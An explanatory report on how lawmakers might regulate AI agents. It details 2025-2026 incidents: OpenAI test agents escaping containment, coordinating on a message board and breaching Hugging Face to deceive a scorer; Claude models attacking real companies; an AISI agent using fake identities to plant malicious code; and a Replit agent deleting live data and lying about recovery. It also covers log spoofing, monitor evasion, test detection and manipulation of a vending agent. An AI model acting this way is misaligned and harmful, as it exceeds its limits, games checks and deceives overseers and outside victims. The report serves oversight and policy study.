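# Regulating AI agents after incidents: rules on behaviour, on capabilities and on deployment contexts

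## What can a rule about AI agents attach to?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, code or accounts, with little human supervision. Companies use agents to write software, sort documents, research questions and deal with customers. In 2025 and 2026, some agents deleted data, exceeded their instructions or broke into the systems of outside organisations, and lawmakers began to propose rules for them. An agent incident is an event in which an agent causes harm or crosses a limit set for it through actions that the people running it did not intend. For example, an agent might wipe its owner's records while trying to repair a bug. The term excludes ordinary misuse, such as a thief using an agent to steal credit card numbers.

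Every rule needs a fact that triggers a legal duty. For AI agents, the main candidates are the underlying model's capabilities, where someone deploys the agent, and what the agent does there. Many laws combine these, but they are worth distinguishing because different people control each one, and a rule based on one can miss an incident that a rule based on another would cover.

### From chatbot to agent

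An AI agent can take actions itself, while a chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives an example from customer service. A generative AI system can answer a customer's question about the status of an order, whereas an agent could work with other software to process the return.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes an AI agent as working in a loop. A language model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, and observes the outcome, which becomes the input for the next round of planning. Software called the harness runs this loop by turning the model's text into actions and the results back into text. Further software, called the scaffold, connects the model to particular tools, files, websites and memory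 stores. Reid and colleagues do not count a system without this loop as an agent, however good its language model.

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to repair a broken login page. The agent might read the error log, guess at a cause, edit a file, run the tests, find that two still fail and try a different repair. The model chose each step based on the results so far, and no programmer wrote the sequence beforehand. The harness can also contain approval checkpoints, where the agent waits for a person to approve the next action.

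There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science, the oldest from 1995, and identifies four properties that agents have to varying degrees: autonomy, the power to affect an environment, the complexity of their goals and the range of their tasks. Companies also disagree about what counts as an agent. According to *Lost in Definition*, a study by the think tank CSIS, IBM and OpenAI do not count chatbots as agents, while McKinsey has suggested that a customer service chatbot is a rudimentary one. A statute that used McKinsey's definition would cover a large share of software that contains a language model, while a narrower statute would give companies a reason to describe their products as something else.

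"Little human supervision" is a matter of degree too. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes four arrangements, from most to least supervised. In the first, a person directs and approves every step. In the second, the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as any write to a database, and in the third it needs approval only at critical ones. In the fourth, the agent works alone and people may audit its actions afterwards. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports in *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that IMDA issued the framework in January 2026 and added new best practices and case studies in May.

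### Three rules for one database

Permissions are the access that people have given an agent, such as credentials, network access, code execution or the power to spend money. Suppose an engineer gives the coding agent that maintains a company's software the password to the company's database, so that it can check whether its repairs work. The password allows whoever holds it to read, change and delete records. While investigating an error, the agent finds that deleting a table would make the error go away.

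A **capability rule** is triggered by what a model can do, or by a stand-in such as the computing power used to train it. In this case, a regulator would examine how well the model inside the agent writes code, finds security holes or carries out long plans, rather than what happened to the database. If the model's skill passes some level, its developer might have to test it, report on it or hold it back, even if nobody ever gave the model access to a live system. Skill is hard to measure, so lawmakers often use a compute threshold instead, an amount of training computation above which legal duties begin. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act does this for the most advanced general-purpose models, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents*. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative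 Greg Casar goes much further and would bar developers from building systems that surpass human cognition and performance.

A **deployment-context rule** is triggered by the purpose, sector or setting in which someone uses a system. If the database belongs to a hospital, the hospital may have to assess the risks and assign a trained person to watch the agent. If the same agent used the same password to delete a hobbyist's stamp catalogue, no duty would arise. The EU AI Act also contains such rules. Most of its substantive obligations apply only to "high-risk" systems, and a system can be high-risk because its provider intends it for one of eight areas, including education and the administration of justice, or because it is a safety component in certain products.

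A **behaviour rule** specifies what an agent may do, must not do, or may do only with approval. For example, it could prohibit an agent from deleting records without approval, whether a hospital or a hobbyist uses it and however capable the model is. Singapore's guidance lists deleting a database and making payments above a set amount as critical steps that may need human approval. It also recommends that organisations give an agent only the access its task needs, and that users not grant an agent more authority than they have themselves. A legislature could turn each of these recommendations into a legal duty.

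A rule on behaviour could use the five-level scale in Safin and Balta's *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026). At the first level, a model only reasons over text supplied to it. At the second it can use safe local tools, and at the third it has read-only access to outside sources. At the fourth it can write to outside systems in ways that are easy to reverse, such as drafts. At the fifth it makes changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. A lawmaker could require approval only for the fifth level. Safin and Balta add that whether an action is reversible depends on the action and how hard it is to roll back, not on who authorised it. Deleting a table, for example, would rank lower on the scale if a recent backup made the table easy to restore, but not because a manager had approved the deletion.

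An AI agent can comply with the rules for the context it works in while no rule governs its behaviour as an agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through the case of MedScan AI, a medical system at a health centre in the Indian state of Karnataka that is authorised to order a confirmatory test without a human. It complies with India's medical device rules and with the data protection law so far as that law binds it, and would comply with the EU AI Act if its maker sold it in Europe. Yet on this analysis, none of those regimes governs it as an agent or covers the act of ordering the test. In *Regulating AI Agents*, which reads the EU law less harshly, Gardhouse and colleagues find that most agents count as AI systems under the Act and that its human oversight duties apply to the high-risk ones, though they consider those duties ill-suited to systems meant to work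 largely without people.

### Two meanings of "capability"

The word "capability" is confusing here because writers on agents use it for two different things. One is how well the model codes, plans or reasons. The other is what the whole system can do with its tools and permissions.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) uses "capability" in the second sense, to mean an action that the system can carry out on its own with the resources available to it, such as running code, making business transactions or managing files. The engineer who hands over the database password gives the agent a new capability in this sense, but not in the first sense, because the model is no more skilled than before.

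This usage is sensible because many tools do the same job and a single tool can do many jobs, so a list of risky actions stays current longer than a list of risky tools. It works well for an organisation drawing up a register of its own risks. It works less well for sorting laws, because different companies are responsible for a model's skill and for its permissions. The company that trained the model shaped its skill, while the company with the database decided to share the password. From here on, "capability" means the model's skill. Permissions come under behaviour rules, because granting or withholding a password partly determines what the agent may do.

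An agent's skill and permissions combine to produce harm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that the same model can have a hugely different profile depending on its environment and tools, and contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars. If that is right, anyone who measures only the model will rate the two advisers as equally dangerous.

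In Common Dreams' *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* (2026), Gleb Tsipursky, who helps organisations adopt AI, argues that the law should start with permissions because authority is easier to observe than intelligence. A system either can or cannot reach a protected database, while developers could spend years disputing what counts as "human-level" performance. This argument is persuasive for access to a specific database but weaker for broad tools. According to Singapore's guidance, an agent with control of a computer and a browser can take any action that a person could take with them, so one entry in a list of permissions may stand for an almost unlimited set of actions. A skilled agent may also get into systems that nobody opened to it, as happened in the attack on the AI company Hugging Face that prompted Tsipursky's article. How far an agent can exceed the permissions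 people meant to give it therefore depends partly on the model's skill.

### When the duty applies, and to whom

Two further choices apply to all of these rules. The first is timing. A law can require the company to put an approval step before every deletion, and fine it for leaving the step out even if no records are lost. Or the law can set no requirement in advance and let the customers sue if the records are lost. The White House leaned towards the second approach in October 2026, preferring lawsuits to new rules, although experts warned that US law may not cover rogue agents, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

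A legal duty can apply before it brings any benefit. Reid and colleagues distinguish prevention controls, which act before a failure, from recovery controls, which detect a failure under way and limit the damage. A backup is useful only after something has gone wrong, but a law that requires backups has to bind the company beforehand. A duty to keep logs must also apply before an incident, because investigators need those logs to reconstruct what the agent did.

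The second choice is who bears the duty. The developer is the company that trains the model, and the deployer is the company that uses an agent built on it. In the example, the deployer is the company with the database. A single firm can be both developer and deployer. Often another firm builds the agent on the developer's model and sells it to the deployer, and the EU AI Act treats that firm separately, as the provider of the system.

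Two bills in the US House of Representatives show the contrast between rules for developers and rules for deployers. A July 2026 bill would require developers to keep the technical capacity to shut their systems down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* (2026). The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body, to publish standards and guidelines for organisations that run agents. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists a continuous inventory of all agents and tamper-proof logs of their actions among the contents. The bill's sponsors want organisations to know what these systems are, what they can access and who is responsible for them, according to *Gottheimer Introduces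 Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, from Gottheimer's office. In the database example, the July bill would mean that the model's maker could stop the agent, and the Stop Rogue AI Act would help the company know that the agent was there and what it had deleted.

Capability rules fit developers best, since a deployer can do little about a model's skill except choose another model. Behaviour rules can apply to either. A developer can train the model to ask before deleting anything, and a deployer can give it read-only credentials so that deletions fail however it was trained. Gardhouse and colleagues note that developers generally have more technical expertise, while deployers are better placed to understand the setting. They add that developers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone combines their model with particular tools in a particular setting.

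### What someone has to know in advance

In an experiment at Anthropic that Gardhouse and colleagues recount, an agent running an office vending machine found suppliers competently, but also sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person. Tests before release catch only some behaviour of this kind, which makes it hard to choose between the rules, because each requires someone to know something in advance. A capability rule requires a regulator to know how skilled a model is and which skills lead to harm. A deployment-context rule requires someone to know where the agent will be used, and a general-purpose agent can start work at a hospital and for a hobbyist on the same day. A behaviour rule requires someone to think of the harmful action and describe it well enough to forbid it. For example, a ban worded to cover only deleting records would not stop an agent from overwriting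 them all with blanks.

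## What happened in the incidents of 2025 and 2026?

The best-documented agent incident is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and ran them as agents in a test environment meant to be sealed off. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but agents found ways to exchange messages, get onto the internet and enter Hugging Face's systems.

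By early August, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute had disclosed that agents in their tests had also acted against outsiders. A year earlier, a coding agent had wiped a customer's live data during ordinary use. The cases differ in how the agents got access, what people had told them and how long the harm went unnoticed.

### Warning signs at OpenAI from May

Most of the evidence on the build-up comes from OpenAI, which published a technical report on 26 August 2026 together with a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*.

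On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed for its task. It requested the file by leaving a note in an internal store of software packages that many agents shared. The next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the store into an improvised message board. On 26 May, agents got onto the internet through the same store, partly by using information from the board. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at about that time, including internet access that the company had not allowed.

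By late June, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. On 26 June, agents in one of these runs took administrator control of the package store. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about unusual scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not need to stop.

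The agents continued for another week, until their activity overloaded the store and it went down on 4 July. Responders then found an administrator account that the agents had created. OpenAI took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and put a rebuilt version into service on 6 July. The rebuild also erased the messages. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, other staff had by then come across the message board at least twice, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it or see why communication between agents mattered.

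Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the July runs were new and their agents got out through a different flaw. But a fuller investigation in June could have brought the message board to the attention of people with the authority to hold back the July tests. OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have led to a faster response, and has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run.

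### The intrusion, 8 to 21 July

The rebuilt store did not contain the agents for long. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent reached a public website, and by that evening agents had set up a new message board. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and shared them on the board.

The intrusion itself began early on 11 July, when agents extracted confidential information, including further credentials, from Hugging Face's servers. That afternoon they ran their own commands on a server for the first time. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the company's live servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for its databases, cloud accounts and staff messaging system.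 One agent altered a private code repository and proposed a change to the company's software, but the change never reached a release. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wrote that an autonomous system of AI agents had run the entire attack, but that it did not know which model was involved. Its monitoring, which uses language models to pick out serious signals from routine noise, had flagged the intrusion. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, and it reported the attack to law enforcement.

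To investigate the attack on the company, Hugging Face's staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first turned to commercial AI models for help, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. OpenAI had switched off filters of this kind for its test. Hugging Face's staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights that they could run on their own machines.

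OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. It discovered that its own agents were involved after an alert about its network on 19 July. Agents running on another internal model had found material left behind by the earlier agents and used it to take administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because of the attack, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same event.

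OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. A week later it added that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the day before the 21 July disclosure OpenAI had reported pausing a pre-release model that escaped a test environment and posted to the code-hosting site GitHub.

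### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

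Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be attacked through the intended flaw. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Each agent had instructions to use only the specified flaw, with a warning that it would fail if it used any other method. An agent with an impossible task therefore had no permitted way to succeed, and it got no reward for giving up.

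Within hours of setting up the new board, agents found a way to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got the answer, so they spent much of their later work trying to deceive this scorer. METR found that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly a search for information about the scorer, whereas OpenAI's first disclosure had described it as an attempt to steal the solutions. OpenAI's version of the test did not contain the check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

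The reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked shows that many recognised that the attack went beyond their task. In an example that OpenAI published, an agent noted that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems and paused. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents refused to take part, and one called the intrusion "clearly unethical", but Redwood Research reports in the web version of the investigation that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time quickly joined the attack.

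It is hard to blame the incident on a missing instruction, because the agents had a clear rule about which method to use and many could describe how they were breaking it. They ran without the safeguards (filters, monitoring and approval steps) that OpenAI applies to its public products. OpenAI had switched off its filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full skill. Its system for monitoring agents' reasoning covered much of its other internal work but not these tests.

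OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI designed the tests and improved its monitoring after it knew what had happened, so the monitoring might do less well against an unfamiliar kind of attack.

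### How far the investigation reached

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The company limited their review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and the takeover of OpenAI's cluster on 19 July. The agreed questions also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI responded. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, but the researchers state that they noted any omission important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

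The researchers needed that access because there was too much evidence to read. It included about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They relied on AI agents to search these records and checked a small part by hand. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The researchers caught several errors, expected that others remained and could not rule out that the model had misled them. They could not question the main research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

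Some of the records were unreliable. Agents had experimented with making it look as if they had run a different command, and the researchers found successful examples in about 7% of the records. These were small tests, and the researchers saw no sign that they hid anything important. OpenAI, however, reported that no such attempt it observed had affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters because investigators and courts would depend on these logs.

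The investigation is still much stronger evidence than a company's account alone. Hugging Face's disclosure is a further check, because it described an attack by AI agents five days before OpenAI accepted responsibility. It also counts against the idea that the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful models, which some commentators wondered about, according to the legal news service Out-Law. Hugging Face detected the attack, shut it down and went to the authorities without knowing whose model was responsible.

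### Anthropic's review

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records for similar events. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, after finding signs that its model Claude might have reached the internet. It had identified three incidents by 24 July. It contacted the organisations concerned on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

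Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude entered the real systems of three outside organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, but it is a poor estimate of how often Claude would attack a real system it came across, because the total includes all the runs reviewed, whether or not Claude encountered an outside system.

These agents were working in, or interacting with, an environment supplied by the testing company Irregular. Because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, the environment had a live internet connection, so the agents did not have to break out. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, and was asked to find a piece of secret information hidden on another machine. The instructions set no limits on where it could look. Anthropic had turned off the filters and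 monitoring that it uses to prevent misuse of its public models, but had kept the models' safety training.

The three models involved reacted differently once there were signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name instead. It did this in four runs, obtaining credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, its reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason.
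- Claude Mythos 5 published a software package containing malicious code on a public registry, where it remained for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials taken from it to get further into that company's systems. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then talked itself into believing that the environment was a simulation.
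- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it found evidence that the target had no connection with the exercise, it concluded that the system was real and stopped.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. There is a good case for this, since an agent told to attack a simulated network is doing its job if it has no reason to think the network is real. The explanation fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model kept going after it recognised a real company. Anthropic also judged that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

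Only the most recent of the three models stopped, and it had already broken into a real system by then. Anthropic cautions against treating this as strong evidence that newer models behave better, because the models faced different tasks and nobody had set up a controlled comparison.

Unlike Hugging Face, the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. The earliest incident dated from April, so some of the activity had gone unnoticed for about three months, and it might have remained unnoticed if OpenAI had not published its own case.

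### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. It disclosed in its *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, that agents in one of its evaluations had acted against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. By then OpenAI had announced its incident, and Anthropic was reviewing its records.

AISI ran seven models on simulated computer networks, 122 times in total, and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread over ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures do not establish a reliable rate for either model, because the runs influenced one another. One Mythos 5 agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions were part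 of a single line of activity.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who was suspicious of one file opened it in a secure environment. AISI found no real-world harm, but noted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were alert.

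AISI had deliberately provided internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. The agents used this access for a purpose AISI had not intended, but they did not escape. Out-Law, citing AISI's technical paper, reports that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they could not do on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge appear unsolvable unless the agent exceeded its scope. This resembles the impossible tasks at OpenAI, but it can only be part of the explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

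AISI had no system designed to watch what agents were doing during the test, so the activity, which began on 25 July, was caught by its general security monitoring. On 28 July, an alert showed data leaving through an anonymity network. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of that alert, much faster than OpenAI had reacted to its own early warnings.

### A case from ordinary use

All of these tests were run with safeguards switched off and were meant to measure how well agents could attack. Neither was true of the incident with Replit's coding agent. In July 2025 the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying it out (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and, according to SFist (2025), had told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them.

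Afterwards, the agent falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, which he then recovered himself. The agent also produced an apology in which it claimed to have panicked. The apology drew much attention, but it is weak evidence about the cause, since a language model can write a plausible explanation for its actions without an accurate record of why it took them. Nothing separated the development database from the live one, so the freeze depended on the agent following an instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of the two databases and a mode in which the agent could only plan.

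Nobody directed the Replit agent to do harm, but an outsider could also use a company's AI tool to harm the company. For example, thieves could hijack a company's payment tool and make it send them money. That would not be an agent incident in the sense used here, because people would have directed the harm. Still, a company that gives an AI tool broad permissions has to consider both what an outsider could do with them and what the tool might do by mistake. Limiting permissions could reduce both risks, whereas better training against unwanted behaviour would mainly reduce the tool's own mistakes.

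### How common are agent incidents?

Nobody has a reliable count of the incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the best-known list, contains 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intention. METR collected them for its May 2026 report on AI companies' internal agents, which came out before the events at Hugging Face. The Decoder reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for that report.

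Of the 44 cases, 18 came from METR's own evaluations, two came from companies that shared them anonymously, and 24 came from public documents. Anthropic's published reports on its models supplied 21 of the public cases, and an OpenAI blog post supplied the other three. These counts depend on what each company chose to publish, so they don't show whether Anthropic's agents misbehave more often than OpenAI's. METR had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, but it selected the most interesting cases from its own tests and left out many others.

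METR graded each case on how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its task and how much it had done to hide this. It found elements of both in 25 cases. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. METR found no case in which an agent had effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. The Hugging Face incident partly fits that conclusion. OpenAI's tools raised an alert on 27 June, but people saw it and let the run continue.

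To estimate how often agents misbehave, researchers need to know how many sessions went well. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* comes closer to such an estimate because it examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. It found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in around 2% of sessions, and of agents misrepresenting their success in around 2%. Examples include adding code to the main version of a program without authorisation and falsely claiming that a reviewing agent had approved it. If these rates are typical, a company that runs 1,000 sessions a day could expect about 20 severe cases of each kind daily. A law that required companies to report every case would therefore produce a very large number of reports, most of them about behaviour far less harmful than a break-in.

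OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* reports a larger number, from a study of conversations that users had posted on X. The study found 698 credible cases of scheming (an AI system secretly working against its users' wishes) or closely related behaviour. OraCore's headline gives a fivefold rise in six months. Cases also grew faster than general discussion of AI misbehaviour, which suggests that public interest alone does not explain the increase. But people tend to post the strangest things that happen to them, and the number of people using agents was also growing. The study is therefore better evidence that such behaviour occurs outside laboratories than of how quickly it is becoming more common.

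### The agent incidents compared

| Case | Setting | Instructions to the agent | Safeguards switched off | Who noticed, and how long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's test environment, without direct internet access | Complete the task using only the specified software flaw | Filters against cyberattacks and other protections used in public products; monitoring of agents' reasoning did not cover the tests | Hugging Face, within about two days of the intrusion; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, nine days after it began |
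| Anthropic, disclosed July 2026 | A partner's test environment, connected to the internet by mistake | Find the hidden information; this is a simulation with no internet access | Filters and monitoring against misuse | Anthropic, in a review of past tests; about three months for the earliest case |
| AISI, July 2026 | Government tests with deliberate internet access | Solve the cybersecurity challenge; no explicit limits on using the internet | The developers' filters against cyberattacks | AISI's security team, on the fourth day; it stopped the runs within an hour of the alert |
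| Replit, July 2025 | A customer's trial of a coding agent with access to live data | Make no changes during the freeze, and show proposed changes first | None known, but nothing separated the development and live databases | The customer, who made it public on 18 July; press accounts do not give the delay |

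## How far can an agent's behaviour be predicted before it acts?

Tests before release measure an agent's average skill fairly well but are much worse at predicting its rare failures. This matters for any rule that applies before harm occurs, because a rare failure becomes a daily event once people run an agent millions of times. Rare failures are hard to predict because they may not show up in any practical number of trials, test conditions differ from real ones, models can often detect that they are being tested, and agents behave differently in groups.

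### Rare failures need very many trials

If an agent's true failure rate is p and its runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%, which is about 3/n. A hundred runs without a failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the agent fails less than about 3% of the time. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 runs without a failure, or about 474,000 runs if one of them fails. An agent that met this standard could still fail an average of up to ten times a day if people ran it a million times a day.

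In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, six of 141,006 runs involved intrusions, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a million comparable runs a day would lead to about 43 intrusions a day. This estimate is rough because it is based on only six intrusions. If the runs were independent, the 95% range would be about 16 to 93 a day, but four of the six intrusions occurred in the same scenario, so the true uncertainty is larger.

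Ordinary use is unlikely to produce 43 break-ins a day, because these were hacking exercises run without the usual safeguards. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened. Ordinary use also carries risks that these tests did not measure, such as a coding agent with a password to its owner's live data. The figure is therefore a poor guide to other kinds of harm, and could be too low for some of them.

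Developers can make up for some of the missing trials by extrapolating. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that a typical test contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use handle billions a day. The researchers estimate the probability that each test query produces a harmful reply, which is often tiny but not zero. This gives more information than recording whether one reply was harmful. The highest probability in a set of queries tends to rise as the set grows, and after a logarithmic transformation the relationship is close to a straight line. The researchers therefore fit a line to the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extend it to a larger number of queries.

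"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" used results from 900 queries to forecast risk across 90,000, and 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Developers can use forecasts this accurate to decide which problems to investigate, but they are too rough for a law that sets a maximum failure rate. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same mix as the real ones, which is often untrue.

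### A test differs from real use

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) measures how much realism improves predictions of a chatbot's behaviour. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a newer model write the next reply. They counted 20 types of misbehaviour in the replies and compared the rates with those seen after the newer model's release. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

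The simulation was right 92% of the time about whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common, counting only types whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, were right 54% of the time on the same types, little better than chance. Those tests are still useful for finding out what a model does under pressure, but they don't show which problems customers will meet more often.

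The simulation also greatly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the software used for the simulation and that of the live product. Without such differences, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that the new model would misbehave at the same rates as the old one, partly because many of the rates barely changed.

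Realism is harder to achieve for agents because they act on things outside the conversation. A typical run can involve hundreds of tool calls, and recreating every database and website as it stood at the time may be impossible. Letting an unreleased model work on the live versions could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has a second language model generate the tools' responses, using a copy of the code and records of earlier responses. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to pick the real run out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, so it could hardly tell them apart. When the simulator didn't have the code and records, the model chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time.

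The people an agent deals with may be even harder to simulate. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) continued the company's vending-machine experiment, in which customers dealt with an agent called Claudius over Slack. After the first version lost money, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave Claudius newer models and better tools, and told it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks then largely disappeared. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less, approving requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic adds that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts, so part of the improvement may have come from a change in customers' behaviour.

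In November 2025, Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* journalists try the machine. According to Joanna Stern's account, republished by To Vima, the first version of Claudius kept to the rules while only a handful of people could message it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One needed more than 140 messages to persuade it to hold a free-for-all, and another got it to cut every price to zero by inventing a company rule. Claudius gave away a PlayStation 5 and ended up more than $1,000 in the red. The newsroom then received the improved version, which refused such requests until a journalist produced forged documents in which a board suspended the chief executive's powers. Claudius then made everything free again.

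Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the $1,000 loss to the same system that had done well in Anthropic's offices. Stern reports that an older version lost that money, but that the improved version also failed in the newsroom. The journalists were not typical customers, since Anthropic had invited them to find weaknesses, and the model had fewer safeguards than the public version of Claude. The first week is still informative, because Claudius was strict at first and went bankrupt once more people could talk to it, although the model, the machine and the task stayed the same.

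### Models can often recognise a test

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or worse if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. Either way, the test result predicts its behaviour in use less reliably.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 records came from tests (413) and which from real use (333). Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

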